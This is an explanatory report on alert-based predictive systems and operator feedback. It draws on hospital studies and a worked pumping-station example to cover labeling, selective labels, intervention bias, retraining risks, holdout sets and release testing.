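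Several encouraging studies compare outcomes before and after alerts were introduced. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied a British hospital where monitors sent abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports that deaths within 30 days of a kidney injury fell from 36.7% to 30.5% after a hospital introduced alerts and a standard set of treatments. Both falls may be real, as was the fall in cardiac arrests at the Royal Free, but a before-and-after comparison alone cannot show that alerts caused them.

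Alerts can also make results look better by changing which patients are counted. Connell and colleagues describe an English study in which the death rate from kidney injury fell while the number of detected cases rose dramatically. If the additional cases were mild, the death rate would fall even if no individual patient did better. A utility that measured damage per detected fault would see the same effect if its new model detected many small faults.

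Comparing alerts that staff answered with alerts they ignored is even less reliable. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* covers 2,906 ward patients whom software flagged as at high risk. Staff could choose whether to review their treatment. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours (about 15 arrests) and in 2.07% of the others (about 31). The analysis adjusted for some differences between the groups, but staff may have had good reasons to respond to some patients and not others, such as doing less for patients who were already dying. Some patients may also have had a cardiac arrest before anyone had time to respond, which would put them in the unanswered group.

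The same problem affects part of the evidence on sepsis alerts. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, reviewed 11 studies from emergency departments. With one multi-hospital system, patients received antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner when staff responded promptly to alerts, but prompt staff may give antibiotics sooner anyway. In a randomised trial, which is more convincing, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alerts, compared with 60% without them. The review found inconsistent evidence that patients do better.

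### Which differences in design matter?

It is unclear from these evaluations whether an alert needs a dedicated team and a fixed response. Connell and colleagues built Streams with both, partly because an earlier randomised trial had found no benefit from kidney alerts sent as text messages without any change in how staff responded. Streams still showed no clear benefit for patients. In the much larger CONCERN trial, fewer patients died even though the icon didn't interrupt anyone. The trial's size may explain why it found an effect when smaller evaluations didn't.

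What the recipient already knows seems a better explanation for differences in speed. People acted sooner on the stroke alert, which often arrives before anyone has looked at the scan, and on Streams, which delivered blood results that might otherwise have waited until the end of the day. The Copenhagen dispatchers were already listening to the caller when the alert appeared, and they didn't speed up. These are only a handful of deployments, and they differed in many other ways, but the pattern suggests that alerts are most useful when nobody is watching, as at an unattended pumping station.

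A faster response leads to a better outcome only if people can still do something useful with the extra time. Stroke doctors can save living brain tissue, while kidney specialists may be dealing with damage that happened days earlier. An alert an hour before a pump stops may save the pump, but one that comes afterwards can only bring the repair forward.

In the Advance Alert Monitor used by Kaiser Permanente, a US health-care organisation, nurses at a remote centre screen the model's alerts before calling the ward, so ward staff don't have to deal with every false one. This is the "both" rule with a screener added before the person who responds. At the pumping station, it would cut the operator's alerts from 218 a month to about 34, but about four of the 18 true ones would never reach her, and the others would arrive later. The design could suit a patient who is getting worse over several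 hours, but not an emergency call, where the dispatcher usually recognises a cardiac arrest in under two minutes. To find out whether the screening itself helps, researchers would have to compare it with sending the same model's alerts straight to the ward.

A utility with many stations could learn a lot from its own rollout by copying the Houston trial. It would run the model at every station from the start but hide the alerts, then reveal them at a few stations at a time in random order. It should count how often a blockage stops a pump, as well as how quickly operators respond. With 20 stations and one blockage a month at each, a year would provide about 240 blockages, roughly half of them with alerts visible. That would probably be enough to detect a fall from 50% to 30% in the share of blockages that stop a pump, but not a fall to 40%.

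## How does the system learn from the operator's answers?

The operator of the pumping station answers about 218 alerts a month, and engineers can use her answers to improve the system. They collect the answers, settle disagreements, make a change and test it on data they didn't use to make it. The new version first runs alongside the old one without sending alerts. After the release, engineers watch the results and keep the old version ready in case they need to restore it.

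### What to record

The app should offer four answers: "real fault", "no fault", "cannot tell" and "already known". Without "cannot tell", an unsure operator would have to guess. "Already known" is for a fault that somebody had found before the alert arrived. The alert was still correct, so recording it as "no fault" would train the model to overlook real faults. Recording it as "real fault" would exaggerate how much the alerts help.

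The answer alone doesn't show engineers what to change, so the record needs a few more fields:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Pump start-up | Finding alerts with the same cause |
| Action taken | Started the standby pump at 02:09 | Seeing whether the operator may have prevented the fault |
| Model version and score | Version 14, 8% risk | Comparing versions and checking calibration |
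| Later outcome | Technician found rags in the pump | Correcting the first answer |

The software can fill in the version, the score and most actions automatically. The operator only has to choose an answer and a reason from a short list, with "other" for anything unusual. She should be able to correct an answer she gave at 02:00 the next day, but the software should keep both answers.

Inspectors of metal parts at Los Alamos National Laboratory used to look at each photograph and enter "accept" or "reject" in a spreadsheet, which didn't show where the defect was or why they had rejected the part. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) describe a replacement in which software marks suspected defects and inspectors accept, reject or redraw each one. The team plans to retrain its models on the finished inspections.

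### Why a dismissed notification is not a label

An operator may swipe a notification away because she is driving, because she means to look later, or by accident, and none of these reasons is evidence about the pump. If she swipes away half of the 218 alerts unread and the software records each one as "no fault", about 9 of the 18 true alerts would become training examples of a healthy pump.

An early factory system learned from the warnings that operators ignored. *AI based Safety System for Employees of Manufacturing Industries in Developing Countries* (Das, Panda and colleagues, 2018) describes software that monitored computer-controlled metal-cutting machines. It warned the operator if a step came out of its usual order, or if the machine was in an unsafe position when somebody had to reach into it. When an operator repeatedly ignored the same warning, the software treated this as a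 sign that the job had changed and built a new model of normal behaviour, a process that took about three hours.

Between March and May 2017, a product change altered how long three of the operations took, so the old model raised false alarms. Repeated dismissals of alarms can be an early sign that a model is out of date.

Das and colleagues also assumed the operator's response was correct. They report that operators dealt with 95.61% of the alarms and give the same figure as the system's accuracy. They acknowledge that they couldn't measure operators' mistakes because they had nothing to compare the responses with. They tested the system on stored data, so it is unclear what "dealt with" means.

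The system was meant to protect poorly trained operators from their own mistakes. If one of them regularly reached in too close to the spindle and ignored the warnings, the software would learn that this was normal. It would be safer to have an engineer investigate repeated dismissals, and to retrain the software only if the engineer finds that the process has changed.

### Choosing which cases to ask about

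Engineers can also ask operators about intervals that raised no alert. They can choose these intervals through active learning, which selects the cases whose labels are likely to improve the model most. A 2021 survey by Wu and colleagues describes the basic procedure as selecting samples that the model can't recognise, having people label them, and training the model on the result. A common version, uncertainty sampling, selects the cases closest to the decision threshold.

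At the pumping station, with a threshold of 1%, uncertainty sampling would select some intervals with a predicted risk of about 0.8%. An operator would have to judge about 125 of these to find one fault. Most of the labels would be examples of normal operation, which can help reduce false alerts but teach the system about faults only slowly. Uncertainty sampling also never selects faults with a predicted risk near zero, so engineers should add some randomly chosen intervals.

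These questions can wait until the daytime. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works at this slower pace at EDF, the French electricity producer. Every day, software compares the next day's production forecasts with three years of history and emails experts a list of the most unusual forecasts, kept short so that the experts don't tire of it. A utility could send its operators a similar list with a few questions on it.

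### Settling disagreements

If the operator answers "no fault" and a technician later finds rags in the pump, the technician's finding should replace her answer. If nobody opened the pump and two operators disagree, engineers can leave the case out of training or mark it as uncertain.

People can also agree that a fault occurred but disagree about its extent. Szklarzewski and colleagues point out that experts may see the same defect on a part and draw its edge in different places. At the station, two operators might identify the same blockage but disagree about whether it began at 01:00 or 01:20. That difference covers five of the four-minute intervals, a quarter of the month's faulty ones. It is better to record one blockage with an uncertain start than to force a label onto every interval.

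Some errors are in data that nobody questioned. When the Los Alamos team compared 19 detection models, the results were worse than the researchers expected from cleaner test sets, so they suspected the training images. They ran every model on the supposedly normal images it had learned from. If six or more models flagged an image, the team selected it for expert review. They did not relabel these images automatically, because models can agree and still be wrong. A utility could use the same check to find blockages that no one reported.

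### Ways to change the system

Suppose the operator gives "pump start-up" as the reason for 120 of the month's 200 false alerts. If engineers can remove those 120 without losing a true alert, 18 of the remaining 98 alerts will be true. Precision rises from about 8% to 18%, and at 20 minutes per check, the operator saves 40 hours a month.

Engineers have several ways to respond to such a finding:

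| Change | What it can correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Too many or too few alerts overall | Cannot separate true and false alerts with similar scores |
| Recalibrate | Wrong percentages | Usually leaves the ranking of intervals as it was |
| Add a rule for a known plant state | False alerts that occur in that state | Can hide a fault that occurs in the same state |
| Correct stored examples | Normal patterns the model hasn't seen | Works only with some kinds of model |
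| Retrain | All of these, and new kinds of fault | Needs many good labels and can spoil what worked before |

A rule would suit the start-up alerts better than a higher threshold, which would also remove true alerts with similar scores. The rule should use the pump controller's record of when the pump started, because the operator gives her reason only after she receives the alert.

Engineers should then count every alert during a start-up, including any that were true. Even if all 120 were false, they would not quite be enough evidence to delete such alerts. When none of $n$ independent cases is a fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 120 alerts this limit is 2.5%, which is above the 1% threshold for a check. It takes about 300 start-up alerts without a fault, or two and a half months' worth, to bring the limit down to 1%.

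In the meantime, the software could hold start-up alerts for ten minutes and send them only if the risk is still high, although this would give the operator ten minutes less to respond to a real blockage.

### Correcting stored examples without retraining

Retraining takes specialists and time. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) tests a way for inspectors to correct a model without retraining it. The detector, PatchCore, looks for defects in photographs of products. It describes each of 784 patches of a photograph as a list of numbers, and it keeps a memory bank of these lists from good products. To judge a new photograph, it measures how far each patch is from the nine most similar patches in the bank. The most unusual patch determines the photograph's score.

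If an inspector says that a flagged product is fine, the software adds patches from its photograph to the bank, so similar products get lower scores. It adds only patches that are further from the bank than is typical for a good product. Without this filter, corrections to a well-filled bank made the detector significantly worse on 4 of 15 kinds of product and material. With the filter, only one got worse.

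The method helped most when it started with little data. When the detector started with ten photographs of good items, corrections significantly improved its results in 12 of the 15 categories and significantly harmed them in none. For metal nuts, the detector's AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen defective item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one) rose from 0.68 to 0.93. An uncorrected bank built from all 220 training photographs reached 0.90.

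Abbas and colleagues also compared random order with uncertainty sampling. On a well-filled bank, the final results were nearly the same, since the simulated reviewer went through most of the errors either way. For metal nuts, uncertainty sampling reached the best result after an average of 4 reviews, compared with 9 for random order, so it may save time even where it doesn't improve the outcome.

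Correcting missed defects did not work. The software deleted the stored patches most similar to part of the missed defect, which was meant to make similar defects stand out. In a separate test on toothbrushes, all of the improvement came from correcting false alarms. The method could therefore suit the station's start-up alerts, but engineers would need to use reports of missed blockages in some other way, such as for retraining.

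These tests used a simulated reviewer instead of real inspectors. Its answers came from the dataset's correct labels, so it never made a mistake. In practice, a single defect recorded as normal could do lasting damage to a small bank. The simulation also presented only the cases that the detector had got wrong, which a real inspector can't know in advance. That matters less at the station, where 200 of the 218 alerts are wrong.

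### A threshold with a guarantee

The system can also use people's answers to set the threshold continuously. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) presents a method for software that sends unfamiliar inputs, such as a brain scan showing a disease the model has never seen, to an expert. The method limits the false-positive rate. In the paper, a familiar input counts as "positive", so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the software accepts as familiar. At the pumping station, this would be a missed fault. A limit of 5% would mean a sensitivity of at least 95%, with no limit on false alerts.

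The method works as follows:

1. At first, an expert checks every input.
2. For each possible threshold, the software uses the expert's answers to estimate the share of unfamiliar inputs that would get through.
3. It adds a safety margin, which shrinks as the expert confirms more unfamiliar inputs.
4. It chooses the threshold that sends the fewest inputs to the expert while keeping the estimate plus the margin at or below 5%.
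5. From then on, the expert checks everything the software flags and a random 20% of the rest. Each unfamiliar input in this random sample counts five times, because about four others like it went unchecked.

If $\lambda$ is the familiarity score below which an input goes to the expert, $\hat m_t(\lambda)$ the estimated share of unfamiliar inputs missed by time $t$, and $\psi_t$ the margin, the fourth step is

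$$\hat\lambda_t=\min\{\lambda:\hat m_t(\lambda)+\psi_t\le 0.05\}$$

An ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow because it is valid for only one check of the data, and the software rechecks the data after every answer. The software therefore uses a wider margin that holds at all times and for all thresholds at once.

The guarantee assumes that the inputs are independent, that the unfamiliar ones keep coming from the same distribution, and that the expert is always right. It still holds if normal inputs change or unfamiliar ones become more or less common. The station clearly breaks the first assumption, since one blockage produces a series of similar readings, and a new kind of fault would break the second.

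On image benchmarks, the usual fixed thresholds let through 60 to 96% of unfamiliar images. The adaptive threshold let through at most 5%, except temporarily after the researchers changed the kind of unfamiliar image. These experiments used a smaller margin than the proof does.

A bigger obstacle for the station is the number of faults the method needs. In simulations where 20% of inputs were unfamiliar, the expert had to check about 1,770 inputs before the software could accept any by itself. When 2.5% were unfamiliar, the expert had to check about 14,200. Both figures include roughly 350 unfamiliar inputs. With 20 faulty intervals a month, the station would take about a year and a half to collect that many, and someone would have to check all 10,000 intervals every month until then. If each month's 20 intervals come from a single blockage and count as one example, collecting enough would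 take almost 30 years.

A looser limit is more realistic. If the utility accepts missing 20% of faults instead of 5%, the formula from the experiments gives a minimum of about 16 blockages, which 20 stations might have in a month. But the experiments allowed a 20% chance that the limit would fail, so the guarantee is fairly weak.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) extended the method to update the score as well as the threshold. In two tests under stable conditions, this increased the share of familiar images that the software could accept without an expert by more than 40%. However, when a new kind of unfamiliar image appeared, the updated scorer at first let more of these images through than the fixed scorer, because it had specialised in the old kind. A station model that has learned a lot about blockages could similarly be worse at detecting its first worn bearing.

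### Testing and releasing a new version

Engineers have to test a change on cases that were not used to make it. On every product where corrections made PatchCore worse on new photographs, its results on the reviewed photographs still improved. Someone who looked only at the reviewed photographs would have thought the method was working. At the station, engineers should set aside whole blockages for testing, because intervals from the same blockage are too alike to count as new data.

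Yamada and colleagues replace the old scorer only if the new one accepts more of the familiar inputs, by more than twice a statistical error margin. Removing the 120 start-up alerts would lower the station's false-positive rate from 2% to 0.8%, an improvement of 1.2 percentage points. With one month of data and 95% confidence, the rule requires an improvement of 2.7 points, which is impossible when the rate is only 2%. With six months of data it requires 1.1 points, so the change would just pass.

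That is stricter than necessary. Engineers can run both versions on the same intervals and examine the alerts that only one of them raises, which takes much less data. They should also run the new version on every recorded blockage, in case it raises fewer alerts because it misses faults.

The new version should then run silently at the station. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested detectors on simulated disturbances, both in a simulator and in data from a real plant. Detectors that ranked higher on the simulator tended to rank higher on the plant data too, but their alarm rates did not carry over. A utility therefore has to count a new model's alerts on site before it knows how much work they will cause.

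A month of silent running gives a fair idea of the workload, but it may include only one blockage, so it shows little about sensitivity. Operators will not have answered the alerts that only the new version would have sent, so someone needs to check a sample of these before the release.

Engineers can release the new version at a few stations first. They should decide beforehand what would make them go back to the old one, such as a doubling in the number of alerts or a missed blockage that the old version would have caught. They can only detect such a miss if the old version keeps running silently. Going back means restoring the old thresholds, rules and stored examples as well as the model, so the version number in each record should cover all of them.

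### Feedback from inspectors in a mine

*MonitorVLM-v2* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) describes a model used in an underground mine that looks at three video frames and chooses which of 35 safety rules, if any, somebody is breaking. It suggests one answer for an inspector to confirm when its confidence is high, and three when its confidence is low. Over a few rounds of corrections, inspectors only have to correct the rule number, which takes less work than correcting a written explanation.

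Before the trial, the researchers ran four rounds of feedback on older and pilot footage from the mine. In each round, inspectors reviewed uncertain predictions and typical errors, and 500 corrected clips went into the training data. Accuracy rose from 69.84% to 77.21%, while a model that received no feedback stayed near 69.90%.

The improvement is probably real, but it is hard to know what caused it. Wu and colleagues don't say which clips they used to measure it. They also didn't train a model on 2,000 randomly chosen clips for comparison, so the gain may come from having more data rather than from choosing difficult cases.

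The finished model then monitored ten cameras for four months. Two inspectors in alternating shifts watched the same cameras for 18 hours a day. The mine confirmed 96 violations:

| Found by | Violations |
|---|---|
| The system only | 64 |
| Both | 25 |
| The inspectors only | 7 |

The system found 89 violations, 2.8 times as many as the 32 the inspectors found. Part of the difference is due to the six hours a night when no inspector was watching. Per hour of monitoring, the system found about 2.1 times as many.

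The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many violations both missed. The system found 25 of the 32 violations the inspectors found, or 78%. If it found the same share of all violations, there were about 114, and both missed 18 of them. The real number missed is probably higher, because badly lit or partly hidden scenes are difficult for both people and software.

The trial doesn't show how many false alerts the inspectors had to reject. Before the feedback rounds, the model had wrongly flagged 75 of the 130 test clips that contained no violation. In live video, where violations are rare, a similar rate would overwhelm the inspectors with false alerts. The researchers list only seven incorrect identifications over the four months, which is hard to reconcile with the test result unless those 130 clips were unusually difficult.

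All four rounds of feedback took place before the trial began, so the trial also did not test learning during operation. But the mine did collect the labels for a fifth round, because a person confirmed every prediction before it entered the record.

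## How can the feedback mislead the system, and how is that prevented?

Operators' answers can make a model worse even when every answer is honest. Operators mostly check intervals that raised an alert, so the records leave out many of the faults the model missed. When an operator responds to an alert and prevents a failure, the alert may later look false because no failure occurred. Engineers who retrain and test a model on the same records may not notice these errors, because the test data contains them too.

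### Faults that nobody looks for

In the example month, the model misses 2 of the station's 20 faulty intervals. Both are among the 9,782 intervals without an alert, which nobody reviews. An engineer who looks only at the reviewed intervals would conclude that there were 18 faults and that the model caught them all.

Researchers call this gap selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem in machine learning in 2017. It also relates the problem to verification bias in medicine, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. Doctors usually order a definitive test only for patients who seem likely to be ill, so the results reveal little about ill patients who seemed well.

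Some missed faults become obvious when a pump stops. But a partial blockage that clears by itself may never reach the records.

Random checks find such faults slowly. With 2 faults in 9,782 silent intervals, somebody would have to check about 4,900 intervals to expect to find one fault, which would take over 1,600 hours at 20 minutes per interval. An operator who wrongly sees a fault in 10% of fault-free intervals would also report about 490 false faults. The checks therefore need better evidence than another look at the readings.

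Sampling near the threshold finds missed faults faster. Suppose 300 of the silent intervals have a predicted risk of about 0.5%, just under the 1% threshold, and contain 1.5 of the 2 missed faults on average. Checking 30 of these a month would find a missed fault about every seven months, whereas checking 30 a month from all the silent intervals would take more than 13 years to find one. This assumes that the model gives most missed faults a fairly high score. A new kind of fault might score near zero, so engineers should also check a few low-scoring intervals, say 1 in 200.

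The resulting sample contains far too many intervals near the threshold. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. A fault found near the threshold, where they check one in ten intervals, counts as 10, and a fault found among the low-scoring intervals, where they check one in 200, counts as 200. The weighted total is right on average, but at these rates engineers would find a low-scoring fault only about once in 33 years. Until then, their estimate would leave out a quarter of the missed faults.

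*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two assumptions to get a single estimate from such data. The first, strict overlap, is that every kind of case has some minimum chance of selection. A utility that checks only alerts violates this assumption, and weighting can't correct for cases that have no chance of selection. The second is that, among cases with the same recorded data, selection doesn't depend on the outcome. An operator violates this if she checks the readings of a station with no alert because she heard a strange noise, since the noise makes a fault more likely but isn't in the data. Her finding is useful, but engineers should keep it out of the weighted sample.

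Experts' past decisions can supply some of the missing labels. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) proposed adding labels where experts consistently make the same decision, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. In simulations reported in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), a method of this kind performed best in every case except its known failure mode. At the station, engineers could label an interval as normal if every operator would dismiss it. But if the operators all share a mistaken belief about, say, pump start-ups, the model will learn it.

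Reports that don't depend on the alerts are another check. If technicians find ten blockages during routine servicing and the model had flagged nine of them, its sensitivity is probably near 90%, but with only ten cases the true rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. As with the violations in the mine, the cases people find are probably also easier for the model to detect, so the estimate would be too high.

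### When a correct alert looks false

A fault can also disappear from the records because operators fixed it. Suppose engineers label an alert as correct only if the pump then failed. The model flags 18 faulty intervals, and operators prevent the failure in 80% of them, or 14.4. Only 3.6 of the 218 alerts are then followed by a failure, so measured precision falls from 8% to 1.7%. Measured sensitivity also falls, from 90% to 64%, because the records show 5.6 failures and the model flagged 3.6 of them. This effect, called intervention bias, grows as operators prevent a larger share of failures.

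Retraining the model on labels that count prevented failures as non-failures makes it miss real risks. If operators prevent four in five failures, readings with a true risk of 4% will appear to have a risk of 0.8%, which is below the 1% alert threshold. The retrained model would no longer produce alerts for those readings. Operators would then stop preventing those failures, and the next round of retraining might bring the alerts back.

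The model could also settle on predictions that lead to poor decisions. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the predicted risk, the prediction could settle at 30% after repeated updates, because it prompts a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The prediction would be accurate, but the patient would be worse off than with full treatment.

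Sometimes the operator's response makes a false alert look correct. If an operator shuts down the pump after every alert, and the label is "pump stopped", measured precision will be 100%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models that stay accurate after deployment while causing harm, and finds that a model may become worse at telling high-risk from low-risk cases because its use is doing good.

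Engineers can avoid much of this by choosing a label that the operator's response can't change. For example, they can label a pump alert by whether a technician finds rags in the pump, rather than by whether the pump fails. The rags are there before anyone acts, so finding them can confirm the alert even if removing them prevents the failure. This doesn't work if the operator clears the blockage remotely and the rags wash away.

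### Retraining in simulated hospitals

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated intervention bias with records from two US hospital systems. In one simulation, a model predicted which intensive-care patients would die. The researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one and simulated its deployment in the next. They changed the outcome of some correctly flagged patients from death to survival, as if doctors had saved them, then retrained the model on the altered records.

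Even when simulated doctors saved only 5% of the correctly flagged patients, one round of retraining raised the false-positive rate from 56% to 73%, with sensitivity held at 90%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. Simulated neglect may explain some of the damage, since the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly cleared. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining does harm even with little or no such neglect.

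Intervention bias can also affect models that predict a different outcome. In another simulation, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, and preventing the injury also prevented some deaths. When half of the correct kidney predictions led to prevention, a model later trained to predict deaths had a false-positive rate of 46% instead of 37%. Similarly, acting on blockage alerts could bias the records used to train a later model that predicts sewage overflows.

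Retraining isn't harmful in itself. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining every six months improved the model's ranking of patients from an AUROC of 0.875 to 0.893. The simulation used past records, so the model's predictions couldn't have changed who was admitted.

Developers already face this problem outside simulations. Scottish general practitioners could see scores from version 3 of SPARRA, which predicts emergency hospital admissions, while researchers were preparing version 4. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that doctors may act on these scores, which would affect the records used for version 4.

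### Copied and hurried answers

Operators' answers can also make false alerts look true. The operator in the earlier example who confirmed 40% of false alerts would answer "real fault" about 94 times a month, and about 80 of those answers would be wrong. Precision calculated from her answers would be 43%, when the true figure is 8%. If engineers counted only failures, the same alerts would give 1.7%, so a result near 8% could mean only that the two errors had cancelled out.

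Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated retraining a model on answers copied from its own predictions. When clinicians adopted every prediction, the false-positive rate grew uncontrollably with each update.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examines a related case in which a false alarm comes true. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The study assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm ends this way, and retrained the models on the resulting data year after year. With an initial false-positive rate of 20%, a large neural network got worse much faster than a simple model because it could fit the false labels more closely. Its measured performance could still look stable or even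 better, because the test labels contained the same errors.

In these simulations, the best remedy for hospital data was to discard every case the model had flagged. At the station, that would remove 18 of the 20 faulty intervals. Software that tried to pick out only the corrupted labels did little better than chance, and on one dataset no better. Correcting a random half of the errors worked better than raising the threshold to halve the false-positive rate, which removes only errors close to the threshold. A utility that can recheck only some of its alerts should therefore include some with high scores.

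Running a new version silently, as engineers should do before a release, can't reveal copying, because nobody can copy an alert they never saw.

Hurried answers are harder to detect. An operator who presses "no fault" for every alert without looking will agree with later findings about 92% of the time, because 200 of the 218 alerts are false, but she will have dismissed all 18 true ones. Engineers should therefore count separately how many true alerts she confirms. The app could also record whether she opened the readings and how long she took. A quick answer isn't necessarily careless, since she may have just spoken to someone at the station. But if she dismissed an alert without opening anything or giving a reason, engineers should treat the case as unlabelled. Such answers are probably most common during storms, when operators are busiest and faults may also be more frequent.

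### Uncertain fault times

An operator may know that a fault occurred but not when it began. Alamir and Dion (2024) point out in *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* that operators often label a machine as faulty only once they can see the effects, or at the next inspection. If the model detected the fault before then, its first alerts count as false alarms.

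Suppose one blockage spans all 20 faulty intervals, but the operator records its start ten intervals late. Nine of the model's 18 hits come before the recorded start, so they count as false alarms and measured precision falls to 4.1% (9 of 218). A slower model that missed those nine but was otherwise identical would score slightly higher, at 4.3% (9 of 209), even though it gave the operator about 40 minutes less to act.

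Labels can also cover intervals when the fault doesn't show in the data. Alamir and Dion give the example of a faulty brake, which shows up only when somebody brakes. At the station, a worn standby pump might look normal whenever it is off. If engineers label those idle intervals as faulty, the model will seem to miss a fault that the sensors couldn't detect.

The simplest solution is to leave the uncertain period out of precision calculations and judge the model once per blockage. Engineers can then measure how long before the failure, or before the technician's discovery, the first alert arrived. They might also use the pump's readings to adjust the recorded start of the blockage, but they should do this without seeing the model's alerts, because otherwise they will tend to place the start where the model first reacted.

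The definition of a fault can change too. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes how models trained on an older definition of sepsis performed erratically after international guidelines adopted a new one in 2016. If a utility starts counting partial blockages as faults, it needs to relabel its old records or keep them separate from the new ones.

### Second reviews and recorded actions

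A blind second review can show how much operators copy the machine. Another operator looks at the readings without seeing the alert, the score or the first operator's answer. Reviewing a random fifth of the alerts this way would add about 44 reviews a month. If the second operator confirms far fewer false alerts than the first, the alert probably influenced the first. The review won't catch errors that both operators make, such as those caused by a broken sensor.

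Adam and colleagues suggest choosing a random fraction of patients and recording the clinician's opinion immediately before and after the prediction appears. This resembles the blind first look described earlier for less urgent alerts.

The record should also show what the operator did. Vaid and colleagues strongly recommend that hospitals track how and when clinicians act on predictions, but that record alone doesn't fix the labels. A model given an extra input showing whether doctors had acted tended to rely on it too much. Leaving out the patients whose doctors had acted helped, but didn't fully restore performance. At the station, leaving out such cases would also remove most of the true alerts. It would be better to label a case where the operator acted "possibly prevented" instead of "no fault", and to send a technician to look for rags at the next visit.

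Recorded actions also allow a statistical correction. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, add back the failures that alerts prevented. For the station, the calculation is

$$\text{true precision}=\frac{\text{recorded failures after alerts}+\text{failures prevented}}{\text{alerts}}=\frac{3.6+14.4}{218}\approx 8\%$$

The figure of 14.4 is hard to determine. Engineers have to estimate how often starting the standby pump prevents a failure and how much more often operators start it because of alerts. Comparing answered alerts with ignored ones would be as unreliable here as in the hospital studies.

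The method recovered the true figures in simulations, but it assumes that researchers have accounted for everything that influences both the decision to act and the outcome, which no test can confirm. It also allows only one prediction per patient, so a station with a new prediction every four minutes would have to combine them, perhaps into one per day. Finally, it assumes that the model affects people only through its alerts, which is untrue if an operator stops looking at a station because the model has raised no alert.

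### Periods without alerts

Withholding some alerts at random is the most direct way to learn what would have happened without them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues retrain the model only on the records of people without predictions, whom they call a holdout set. Cases in which an operator saw an alert and did nothing can't replace a random sample, because operators tend to ignore the alerts that look least convincing, so faults are rarer among the ignored alerts.

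A larger holdout set produces a better model but leaves more people without its help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total cost need only grow with the two-thirds power of the population. A population eight times as large would have about four times the total cost, so the method suits large systems best.

A pumping station can't randomise whether to show each alert, because another may follow four minutes later. The utility could instead hide alerts for whole weeks at randomly chosen stations. With 20 stations and one blockage a month at each, hiding alerts for 5% of station-weeks would leave about 12 blockages a year without alerts. If the model flags 90% of blockages and operators prevent 80% of those from causing a pump failure, hiding the alerts would lead to about nine more failed pumps a year. Twelve blockages are too few to train most models, but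 they could show whether a retrained model still detects blockages when nobody intervenes.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses when withholding predictions from patients is acceptable. Choosing patients at random gives the most representative sample, but it withholds help from people without their consent. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice but probably produces an unrepresentative group. Withholding predictions from whole hospitals or regions treats everyone in one place alike, but leaves some places with worse care. If a missing prediction could cause serious harm, even a patient's consent may not justify withholding it.

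Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, however, think it can be unethical not to use a holdout set, because a model without one may become less accurate for everybody. Their argument is persuasive when the outcome is mild or reversible, but not when someone already has a specific warning that another person is in danger.

The pumping station can avoid the conflict if its standby pump starts automatically whenever the main pump stops. If the main pump stops after an alert is hidden, the street stays dry and the utility learns that the prediction was right. The utility risks a repair bill rather than flooded basements nearby. It should still send every high-risk alert and end the test if the standby pump becomes unavailable. It shouldn't hide alerts at a station without a working standby pump.

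### Measuring the whole system

A model that detects fewer faults can still lead to better results if it sends operators fewer alerts. Suppose the current version flags 18 of 20 faults, but operators are so busy that they act in time on only 60% of those flagged. A new version flags 17 but sends half as many alerts, so operators act in time on 80%. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%, but the share of all faults that operators act on in time rises from 54% to 68%.

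The utility should therefore measure what the model and the operators achieve together:

| Measure | What to count at the station | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught by either party | Faults that the model or an operator found in time, as a share of all known faults | Looks better if nobody searches for missed faults |
| Response time | Minutes from the first alert to an effective action | Looks better if unanswered alerts are left out |
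| Needless interventions | Drives and pump starts with no fault | Can include faults that the operator prevented |
| Harm | Failed pumps, overflows and injuries | Varies with the weather and may be too rare to show a change |

No single measure is enough, because a utility could reduce needless interventions to zero by ignoring every alert, but more pumps would then fail. A staggered rollout like the one in Houston would help separate the effect of a new version from that of a dry summer.

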